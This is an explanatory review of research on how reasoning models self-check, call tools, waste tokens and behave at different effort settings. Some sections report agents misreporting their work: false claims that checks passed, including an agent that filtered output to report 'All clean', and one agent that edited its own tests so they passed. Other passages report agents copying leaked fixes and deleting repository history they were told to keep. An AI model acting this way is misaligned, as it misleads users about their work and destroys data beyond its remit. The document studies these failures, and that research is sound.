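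Training on a larger share of examples with real corrections did not make the model better at correcting itself. Whether 0% or 100% of the examples contained a real correction, the candidate answer that followed a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

The models in this study gained little from checking a finished answer, but reasoning training may still make models better at checking. If a model notices and corrects a wrong sign halfway through a derivation, its first answer will be better, and the study's method doesn't count that improvement as a gain from checking.

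### What sets off a check

Models check more at higher effort settings, and text around the request can suppress checking. Checking also depends on what the model has just written. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the moment just after a correct answer as an uncertain point where the model may either finish or start another round.

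Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested whether models need words like "wait" that open such rounds. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses contained 106 such words on average. They suppressed "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" by lowering their logits. On MATH500, accuracy barely changed and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

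In another experiment, the researchers inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. The probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold at each of the next 20 tokens. Even if that probability had been only one in 10,000 per token, it would rise to one in 100, and the chance of at least one more "wait" within 20 tokens would go from 0.2% to 18%. A model can therefore start a second check partly because it has just started a first one, whether or not its answer needs another check.

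The suppression experiment removed certain words, but the model could still check its work by writing "let me verify this" or substituting its answer back into the equation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that checking is useless. The list of suppressed words also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses in an argument. The model was also prone to loops. Ding and colleagues attribute 86% of its failures without suppression to excessive reflection or to responses cut off at the token limit, compared with 37% with suppression. Since accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common, and a check might have caught some of them. The result is good evidence that this small model wasted many of its checks when solving mathematics problems, but weak evidence about larger models or longer tasks.

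Ding and colleagues also found twice as many of these words in wrong responses as in right ones, but harder problems could explain both.

### Checks that bring in new information

A model that rereads its reasoning can check it only against information it already has. Running a program, looking up a fact or testing code can provide new information. In the formula, a good outside check raises r, because it can expose an error the model would miss, and lowers s, because correct work usually passes.

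The materials-science study gives some support for this. Letting the models write and run Python code raised the scores of four of the five models by 0.7 to 2.7 points and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. It also reduced calculation errors in all five. But the models used the code to produce their answers, so the comparison shows the value of calculation more than that of checking.

A test that a model writes for its own work may be less informative than it seems. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs that simulated how structures respond to loads. Coding agents had submitted them as finished, but they failed an independent evaluation. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to test it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. If both contain the same wrong formula, their results agree and the test misses the error. Other agents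 tested too few shapes or loads, and one passed its own tests by changing them instead of fixing the program.

The study includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the agents' tests caught. It does show that running code doesn't by itself make a check independent. The expected result has to come from a source other than the agent, such as a published solution, a test written by someone else or a measurement.

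### Claims of checks that never happened

Users of coding agents often learn about checks only from the agent's final report. If the agent reports that the work passed its tests, users may skip checking it themselves, so a false report can be worse than no report.

Researchers use different standards for calling an agent's report false. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, requires evidence that the agent had seen a failure, or had left work or a check undone, and then reported the opposite. Under this standard, an agent that saw its tests pass and said so has made an ordinary error if a hidden test later fails. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) use a broader standard in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it, whatever the agent knew.

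By that standard, 162 of 435 randomly sampled reports from real coding sessions (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. These claims included miscounted files, mistaken explanations and false claims about checks. A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 6% misreported the outcome of a check, and another 17% treated a real edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. One agent, for example, filtered a code checker's output to show only the summary line, then reported "All clean". Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

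Anthropic found a much lower rate with a narrower definition. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports 16 false claims that work was done or verified, and 41 guesses stated as fact, across 886 internal sessions. Claude screened the sessions for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, so the count leaves out many smaller inaccuracies of the kind Yang and colleagues included. The system card also includes a case in which Claude said it had tested a revenue-reporting workflow end to end when it had not. According to the article, Claude had run four kinds of offline check but never the workflow itself, which failed as soon as the user ran it.

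Tests designed to provoke false reports can give much higher rates, and they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users will meet the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, where the task normally required a search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. Digital Applied (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's test of whether models summarise their coding work honestly.

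These comparisons suggest that newer models are more honest about their work, but inaccurate self-reporting hasn't declined as fast as other problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real sessions, found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate self-reporting.

Training may be partly responsible for models' false reports about their checks. A reward for working code doesn't depend on whether the model describes its checks accurately, and a grader that accepts the report at face value can reward a false report. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions and learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

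Reports that admit failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports on those tasks, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

A second model can catch many false claims in an agent's reports if it has the agent's records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, and it caught 60% of them. When they instructed it to compare each claim with the records, guided by the kinds of error found earlier, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

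## When models use tools and when they keep going

A tool call can bring in outside evidence, while further reasoning only uses what the model already has. But a call costs money and takes time, and its result can be misleading. On long tasks, the model must decide at every turn whether to call a tool, keep reasoning, or stop.

### What a tool call is worth

A call is worth making if

(accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it) × value of a correct answer > price + cost of the delay

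Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, whose time is worth 1 cent a second. The model can answer from memory, write 2,000 more reasoning tokens or search the web. At Fable 5.2's prices, the reasoning costs 8 cents. It also takes 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so the total is 28 cents. A search costs 1 cent, reading 2,500 tokens of results costs 2 cents and the wait is 3 seconds, so the total is 6 cents. The table shows the average value of each choice after these costs for three questions, using made-up accuracies.

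| Question | From memory | After more reasoning | After a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A famous date | 99% right, 99 cents | 99% right, 71 cents | 97% right, 91 cents |
| An obscure date | 60% right, 60 cents | 63% right, 35 cents | 92% right, 86 cents |
| A logic puzzle | 40% right, 40 cents | 90% right, 62 cents | 45% right, 39 cents |

Searching for the obscure date is better than relying on memory whenever a correct answer is worth more than about 19 cents. Searching for the famous date could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and in this example it lowers accuracy by two points because the model occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one after a poor search result.

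### Needless calls and missing calls

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracies in the formula. They ran seven models on each question without a tool, then with the tool required, and then with the model free to choose whether to use it. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models on 500 requests to describe people or things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. The percentages in brackets are the share of requests on which the model searched the web.

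| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 (32%) | 94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 76 | 72 (30%) | 81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 70 | 83 | 70 (0%) | 88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 70 | 70 (100%) | 83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on a third of the requests and scored no better than it did without searching. Mistral never searched, although always searching would have raised its score by 13 points. Searching also worsened gpt-oss-120b's results on 32% of the 150 requests it handled well from memory.

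The last column shows the better of two results, chosen after both were known, so chance inflates it, as it did the hindsight measures of overthinking. Much of GPT-5.5's nine-point gap could be luck, since searching every time raised its score by only one point. Wu, Lee and colleagues call the column an upper bound rather than a policy a model could follow.

Further evidence suggests that how often models call tools depends little on whether they need them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, sorted grade-school mathematics problems by whether each model solved them in at least half of its unaided attempts. Six commercially available models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.53 tool calls on the problems they usually solved and 0.58 on those they usually failed. Access to tools lowered their accuracy on the first group from 93% to 86% and raised it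 on the second from 16% to 46%. Part of each change may be regression to the mean, because the unaided attempts were apparently used both to sort the problems and to set the baseline. Regression to the mean would not explain the similar rates of tool calls.

Whether a tool call is needless depends on the model as well as the question. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, count a tool as necessary for a question if the model fails at least one of ten attempts without it. They gave four small models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38% of the problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B made needless calls on 15% and missed necessary ones on 39%. On factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often (18%) than it made needless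 ones (13%), so a model that overuses one tool may underuse another.

This label is based on the outcomes of the unaided attempts but doesn't show whether the tool would have helped. It is also strict, since a problem the model solves nine times out of ten still counts as needing a calculator.

### Whether models know when they need a tool

A model might call the wrong tools because it can't tell what it knows, or because it can tell but doesn't act on it. For *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks ranging from easy multiplication and famous facts to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and invented facts that no model could have learned. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

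The researchers fitted probes to six models' activations from just before each model began to respond. The probes compared tasks that the model failed without tools with tasks that it solved without them, and rated the failed task as more in need of tools 89% to 96% of the time. They may have relied partly on obvious cues such as the size of the numbers, but they also did well among tasks of similar difficulty.

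They then acted on the probe's prediction by starting the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. Telling models that tools were expensive also reduced calls, but it removed necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided on hard tasks lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as one avoided on easy tasks.

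Cheng and colleagues also found that most mismatches arose between recognising the need for a tool and calling it. In the late layers that determine the next token, the direction that predicted whether a tool was needed was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted whether the model would call one. As with the probes for reasoning length, the model may barely use a signal that researchers can read.

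Predicting whether a tool call will help is harder than predicting whether the model needs one. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' activations to predict both. The classifiers for need usually beat the models' own judgements, but those for benefit improved on them only slightly and inconsistently. The benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A model's activations therefore seem to contain a fair estimate of its accuracy without the tool, but a poor estimate of its accuracy with the tool.

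### Training models to call tools selectively

Training that rewards only correct answers does not penalize extra tool calls or tokens. Zeng, You and colleagues found that tool calls rose by 65% during such training. When they added a reward for using fewer calls, a 7-billion-parameter model made 67% fewer and a 32-billion-parameter model made 61% fewer, without losing accuracy on mathematics problems. They also trained models to prefer correct answers with few calls over answers with many, which cut calls by 83% in a 32-billion-parameter model and raised accuracy by 3%.

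The same kind of reward can also lead a model to stop calling tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning drove tool use towards zero in agents that answer questions about images, even as accuracy improved. A bonus for successful tool use restored the calls but improved accuracy only modestly. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a similar bonus led a model with an image-zoom tool to correct more of its mistakes by calling the tool, but also to spoil more answers it would have got right without it. A flat bonus or penalty changes how often a model calls a tool, but it may not teach the model when a call would help.

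More selective training needs a label for each call or question, and the labels differ in how much they use the outcome:

- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has another language model judge each call from the question, the tool and the input. Training deducts reward for calls that it considers unnecessary. The judge doesn't use the outcome, but it asks what "a competent model" would need, so training may penalise a weaker model for a call it did need.
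- *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches used in any sufficiently accurate attempt and reduces the reward for searches beyond that number. This is pure hindsight, and one lucky attempt can set the standard.
- *ToolVision* (2026) compares the model's own results with and without tools, and rewards successful tool use only on questions where tools helped. This also uses outcomes, but counting successes over several attempts makes the label less sensitive to luck.

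### When delegation should replace longer reasoning

Some tasks require tracking a state exactly through many steps, and a tool may exist that can do this. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that models should delegate such tasks to the tool because their own reasoning becomes less reliable with every step. Its main example is a puzzle in which the model must turn one ordering of items into another by swapping neighbours. One mistake about the current order usually makes the later steps wrong.

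The paper assumes that the chance of an error at step i is ε₀ + g × i, so it grows as the reasoning gets longer. The chance of getting all m steps right is then at most

exp(−ε₀ × m − g × m(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of 77% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. This close match shows only that a curve of this shape can fit the data, because the fitted values come from the same measurements. With a constant error of 2% per step, the formula would give 55% at 30 steps.

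The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 to 31 steps across the main models tested. With a 95% threshold instead of 50%, GPT-4o's horizon is between two and three steps.

The proposed cause involves attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text. As the text grows, attention spreads over more of it, and the model retrieves the current state less reliably. But the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error that the formula requires. The paper attributes the rest to weakening attention on the most important tokens, which it did not measure separately.

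If the limit is in the architecture, advice about how long to reason should make little difference. The paper tested this on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps:

| Condition | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning unaided | 17% to 42% correct |
| Encouragement to reason at length | 0.6 to 1.2 points better |
| Being told the right number of steps | 3.6 to 6.9 points better |
| Training on 5,000 solutions of ideal length (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 0.9 points better |
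| Access to an exact solver | 76% to 94% correct |

The solver does the whole search, so the model only has to submit the puzzle and copy out the answer. The comparison therefore gives an upper limit on the benefit of delegation. The benefit would be smaller with a tool that made mistakes.

Delegation also did better than unaided work at every depth tested, so the horizon doesn't mark where it becomes worthwhile. That still depends on the price and delay of the call. A slow or expensive tool might not be worth using on puzzles of up to ten steps, where unaided accuracy was above 85%. The horizon is also hard for a model to apply, because a puzzle's depth is the length of its shortest solution, which someone has to find first. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so 31 steps may not be the limit for models from late 2026.

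### Thinking and acting on long tasks

An agent is a model that works over many turns, using tools to act on something outside itself, such as a website or a set of files. At each turn it can plan further or act. Planning can prevent a serious mistake, but only acting reveals anything new about the environment, and an action may be irreversible or count against a limit. This choice is known as the reasoning-action dilemma.

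Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, tried to measure how often agents reason too much or too little. They used 500 mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 165 tasks from GAIA, which often require outside information and several steps. The same small model made all the tool decisions, and one of three models wrote the final answer. GPT-4.1 then classified the complete record of each run as over-reasoning, under-reasoning or adequate.

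| Final model | MATH-500: over, under | MATH-500 accuracy | GAIA: over, under | GAIA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 89%, 5% | 92% | 35%, 62% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68%, 8% | 88% | 38%, 37% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20%, 22% | 50% | 10%, 72% | 5% |

The shift towards under-reasoning on GAIA is plausible, but a limit of 4,096 output tokens makes it hard to interpret. Phi-4-reasoning hit this limit on 164 of the 165 GAIA tasks. Many responses may therefore have looked unfinished because the software cut them off.

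GPT-4.1 was supposed to judge reasoning independently of correctness, yet every case it labelled as under-reasoning had a wrong or incomplete answer. It had read the whole record, so it could easily have seen that a model failed and inferred that the model hadn't reasoned enough. Mia and Amini also didn't vary how much the models could reason on the same tasks, so the labels can't show that more reasoning would have helped.

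### Where agents waste tokens

A better test of whether text was wasted is to delete it and let the agent continue. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* after a language model had marked four kinds of waste in agents' records. Three are restating known information, fetching unchanged information again and padding. The fourth is the detour, a reasonable attempt that turned out to be unnecessary, which they count separately because the agent could not have known that in advance.

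In a test of the labels, restatement and padding were removed from Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked. The model marking these passages saw only the text up to that point, so it didn't need to know the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, where agents work with many unfamiliar tools, it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 56% on MCP-Atlas. Switching reasoning off can also make the rest of a run longer.

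In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, deleting marked text after the first turn lowered success from 75% to 66%. A plan that seems redundant may therefore be useful at the start of a task.

Across six models and four benchmarks, about 18% of output tokens counted as waste under the full definition, and detours made up most of it for almost every model. Waste varied more between benchmarks than between models and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents first have to work out which tools they need. Models that wasted more tokens did not consistently succeed more often.

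Some waste came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Several harnesses started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, and the agents then spent many turns on failed imports and retries. With the same model and effort setting, one harness led to over four times as much reasoning as another.

When Zeng, Lu and colleagues cut off internet access, agents kept trying to install software they could no longer reach. The agents' output grew, but the measured share of waste fell because the marking model labelled each retry as reasonable. Judging steps one at a time can miss that a run should have ended much earlier.

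### One agent quits, another runs out of actions

Agents can also make a mistake by quitting. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, and the agents had to learn what each tool did by trying it. Each episode contained five tasks, with a limit of 100 actions per task. A harder version swapped functions among seven of the names between tasks.

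At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9 of 20 episodes with stable names and 18 of 20 with changing names, and it stopped early in every failure. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 3 and 8 respectively, and it reached the 100-action limit each time. At high effort, Gemini completed all 20 stable-name episodes and 18 of the changing-name ones, so at low effort it had been stopping early on tasks it could complete. This is strong evidence of underthinking because it compares the same model on the same kind of task.

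Sonnet struggled because it searched inefficiently. Suppose the name that used to read files now lists users. The agent can check its notes for the name that used to list users and try that next. Repeating this step finds the file reader in at most six extra calls, because the seven names exchange functions in a single loop. An agent that searches this way and already knows every tool averages 4.25 extra actions per task. Sonnet used about 38 at low effort and 32 at high effort, and Gemini used 24 at high effort. Gemini tried the right next name about as often as it would have by chance.

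The 4.25 figure makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because neither had identified all 28 tools before the names began to change. Some of their extra actions involved tools they had never used successfully.

The benchmark also doesn't penalize agents for each action they take, so quitting can't improve an agent's score. A user who pays for each action might prefer an agent that sometimes gives up. But with changing names, Sonnet used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at high effort (11,652).

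### Learning when to stop thinking and act

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes StreamStop, which learns how much an agent should think before each action. A small language model reads the reasoning as it appears, and after every 16 tokens a classifier decides whether to let the reasoning continue or stop it. Once the reasoning stops, the main model chooses an action based on the reasoning so far. The method needs only the text of the reasoning, so it can work with models whose activations are hidden.

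To train the classifier, Oh and Lee recorded complete reasoning and asked the main model for an action at each of these checkpoints. The label y is 1 if that action matches the one chosen after full reasoning and 0 otherwise. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

reward = γ^t × y

where γ is slightly below 1 and sets the price of waiting. With γ = 0.99, waiting for ten more checkpoints, or 160 tokens, multiplies the reward by about 0.90. If the current action has a 60% chance of matching, the wait is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 66%. Because the records contain the result of stopping at every checkpoint, training can calculate the average reward of a stopping rule exactly, without running the agent again.

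On WebShop, a simulated online shop, StreamStop at γ = 0.99 cut Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning tokens by 42%, and the model succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, compared with 43.0% with full reasoning. A fixed cutoff that used almost as many tokens as StreamStop reached 39.0%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, StreamStop halved the same model's reasoning, and its success rate fell from 52.1% to 49.2%. Success rates there varied by several points between runs, so the drop is uncertain. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ScienceWorld, a rule that used another model's uncertainty succeeded slightly more often than StreamStop with slightly fewer tokens.

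StreamStop's labels depend on the action the agent takes after full reasoning, but making them doesn't require judging whether that action was right. Oh and Lee reduced the risk of copying mistakes by training only on successful episodes, so they did use the final outcome to select training data. Even a successful episode can contain unnecessary actions, and a different action that would have worked equally well counts as a mismatch. Once trained, the classifier uses only the information available when it makes each decision. It decides when the agent should take its next action, but not whether the agent should give up on the task.

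## What the low, medium and high effort settings change

Users of a commercial model can choose an effort setting, usually before they know how hard the task is, but few can train a stopping rule for it.

### What the providers promise

Claude's scale has five levels. Anthropic describes their effect on thinking like this:

| Level | Thinking |
| --- | --- |
| low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks where speed matters |
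| medium | A moderate amount, sometimes none on simple requests |
| high | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks |
| xhigh | Always deep, with extended exploration |
| max | Always, with no limit on depth |

Anthropic passes the effort setting to Claude as text in the prompt, much like the effort line in DeepSeek's training. Anthropic's current guide, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Developers who want a hard limit have to set one separately.

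At lower effort, Claude not only thinks less but also makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. In long agent prompts, low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high effort, which already gives most of the capability gain, and warns that max often adds only a little.

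The same level name can stand for different amounts of work. In late 2025, when only Claude Opus 4.5 supported the setting, high was the top of Anthropic's three levels, but there are now two levels above it. The same level also produces different amounts of thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 5. Leaving the setting out can change the result too, because Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium.

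OpenAI's effort setting has up to seven values, from none to max, and OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every setting. Google's has four, from minimal to high. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says the lower levels constrain the model to fewer thinking tokens. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says the setting controls the maximum depth of thinking, though only as a relative guideline. None of these descriptions gives a token count for a level or says how much accuracy it adds.

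### Eight models at each setting

In the most detailed independent test, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort settings. Two benchmarks, the 2026 AIME (ten attempts per problem) and GPQA Diamond (four attempts per question), need only one response per attempt. The other two test agents, with 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting to limit the study's cost, which came to about $14,000.

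On the AIME and GPQA, more effort usually meant higher accuracy. GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models in the study, rose from 76% on the AIME at low effort to 97% at xhigh. The pattern was less consistent on Terminal-Bench. The table shows the share of tasks that six of the models solved. The top setting is xhigh for the OpenAI models and max for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top |
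| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 61% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 78% | – | 81% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65% | 56% | – | 64% | 70% |

With 89 tasks, each figure is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, so most of the small reversals mean little. But "none" doesn't seem to be just a step below low effort. Inkling did better at "none" than at any other setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 64% of tasks with reasoning off and 18% at low effort, a gap too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored higher on the AIME with thinking off (80%) than at low effort (72%). A model with thinking off can still reason in its visible answer, which may explain the AIME result.

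### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one, even if its total score rises. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed before but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

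The extra thinking may not have caused the failures on those tasks, because an agent run twice at the same setting will also solve some tasks only once. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, whatever the setting. On average, it will solve five tasks at high but fail them at xhigh, and do the reverse on another five. If xhigh instead raises the chance to 60%, the agent will on average gain six tasks and still lose four, even though no task has become harder for it.

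If the two settings were equally good for GPT-5.6-sol, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. The benchmarks' rules may also have caused some losses. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, and SWE-Bench Pro counts a run as failed if it costs more than $5. A long run is more likely than a short one to exceed either limit.

Sun and colleagues checked their conclusion on published runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Each of the five models available still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 going from high to xhigh.

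Losses under this stricter rule could also be due to chance. If an agent solves a task about once in six attempts, it has a 50% chance of at least one success in four runs. The task will therefore appear lost about a quarter of the time even if its success rate hasn't changed. According to a footnote in the paper, the losses occur "at rates comparable to chance". The study therefore shows that higher effort doesn't reliably preserve earlier successes, but not that it makes any particular task harder. This still matters to someone who runs a task once, because paying for xhigh doesn't guarantee success on a task that high would have solved.

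### The cost on tasks that every setting solves

The evidence on cost is much firmer. For each model and benchmark, the researchers compared the average cost of the tasks that the model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were far smaller. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost from low to xhigh rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and about 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro (from 27 cents to $1.24).

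Reasoning tokens account for only part of this. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of model calls per run rose from about 15 to 28, and each call has to process the history of the earlier ones. Input charges alone rose from 17 cents to 60 cents. If the user does nothing else while waiting, adding their time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour brings the cost at xhigh to $4.62.

A user who paid $1.24 for one of these tasks couldn't have known beforehand that it was easy enough to do for 27 cents, and couldn't tell from a successful run afterwards. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, a service such as a car repair whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of the work was necessary.

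Turning reasoning off can make a run more expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. More calls raise the cost because the model rereads the whole history on each turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, the model reads 15 units over five turns and 231 over 21 turns, about 15 times as many. GPT-5.6-luna's input bill rose about 12-fold, and the increase was far larger than the savings on reasoning. A little planning before each action can therefore reduce the total cost.

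### More checking and more copying

To find out how agents used the extra effort, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in records from 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The largest change between the lowest and highest reasoning settings was in evaluation, which includes planning tests, running them and comparing the results with the agent's predictions.

On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both settings, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. This comparison can't show whether the extra checks improved results, because both groups exclude any task that passed at one setting and failed at the other.

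Some runs show that more checking doesn't always help. In a DNA insertion task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the official test rejected the result. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked more but also rewrote a repository's history, deleting a record it was supposed to preserve.

Higher effort also led agents to look for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally contained the project's later history, including the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. On one task, it solved the problem itself with reasoning off, which cost $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then found the official fix, copied it over its own and submitted it, which cost $1.00.

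The researchers removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tasks again. GPT-5.6-sol's results changed as follows:

| Environment | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61% | 73% | 73% | 77% |
| Corrected | 59% | 57% | 61% | 59% |

In the corrected version, this model's entire gain from higher effort disappeared, which suggests that the gain came mostly from copying. With 44 tasks, the test could still have missed a modest real benefit. Other models did improve with higher effort. Kimi K3 rose from 55% at low to 70% at max, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 55% to 73%.

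### Choosing a setting for each task

If some tasks need high effort and others don't, a policy that chooses the effort setting for each task should beat any fixed setting. Sun and colleagues compared three such policies.

The oracle uses the recorded results to pick the lowest effort setting that succeeded, or the lowest setting if all failed. Nobody could use it in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. Like the hindsight measures of overthinking, it also benefits from luck, so no real policy could fully match it.

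In self-routing, the model reads the task description and chooses its own setting. It is prompted to pick the lowest setting that it predicts will solve the task. Self-routing showed no consistent advantage over assigning settings at random. The test was narrow because the model made the choice at its lowest reasoning setting, without attempting the task or explaining its answer. More thought about the choice might help, but any differences between settings that are due to chance can't be predicted from the task description.

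The third policy, which the paper calls naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning setting. If an outside check finds the result wrong, the model starts again at the highest setting. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 83% to 89% and lowered cost by 17% compared with always using xhigh. Across the eight models, the median saving was 25% on the AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy raised costs for four models, including an 88% increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

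A simple formula shows when a retry policy saves money. If the low setting succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

cost = cost at low + (1 − p) × cost at high

Trying low effort first and rerunning failures at high costs less than always using high if the success rate at low is greater than the cost at low divided by the cost at high. When high costs 2.5 times as much, the model has to succeed at low more than 40% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 76% of the time at low, so the formula predicts a saving of about 37%, roughly twice the actual saving. This is probably because tasks the model fails at low effort are harder, so they cost more than average at both settings.

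The improvement in success is less impressive than it looks. The researchers calculated the policy's results from existing runs, counting a task as solved if either the low or the high run had solved it, so the policy's success rate can't be lower than that of the high run alone. Laddering also gets two attempts where the fixed setting gets one. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the DeepSWE runs to compare policies that all allow one retry after a failure.

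| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3%, $0.03 | 57%, $0.31 | 71%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 35%, $0.61 | 65%, $1.69 | 72%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60%, $1.69 | 77%, $3.80 | 80%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44%, $3.81 | 59%, $10.99 | 64%, $17.61 |

(Top means xhigh, and the cost is the average per task.)

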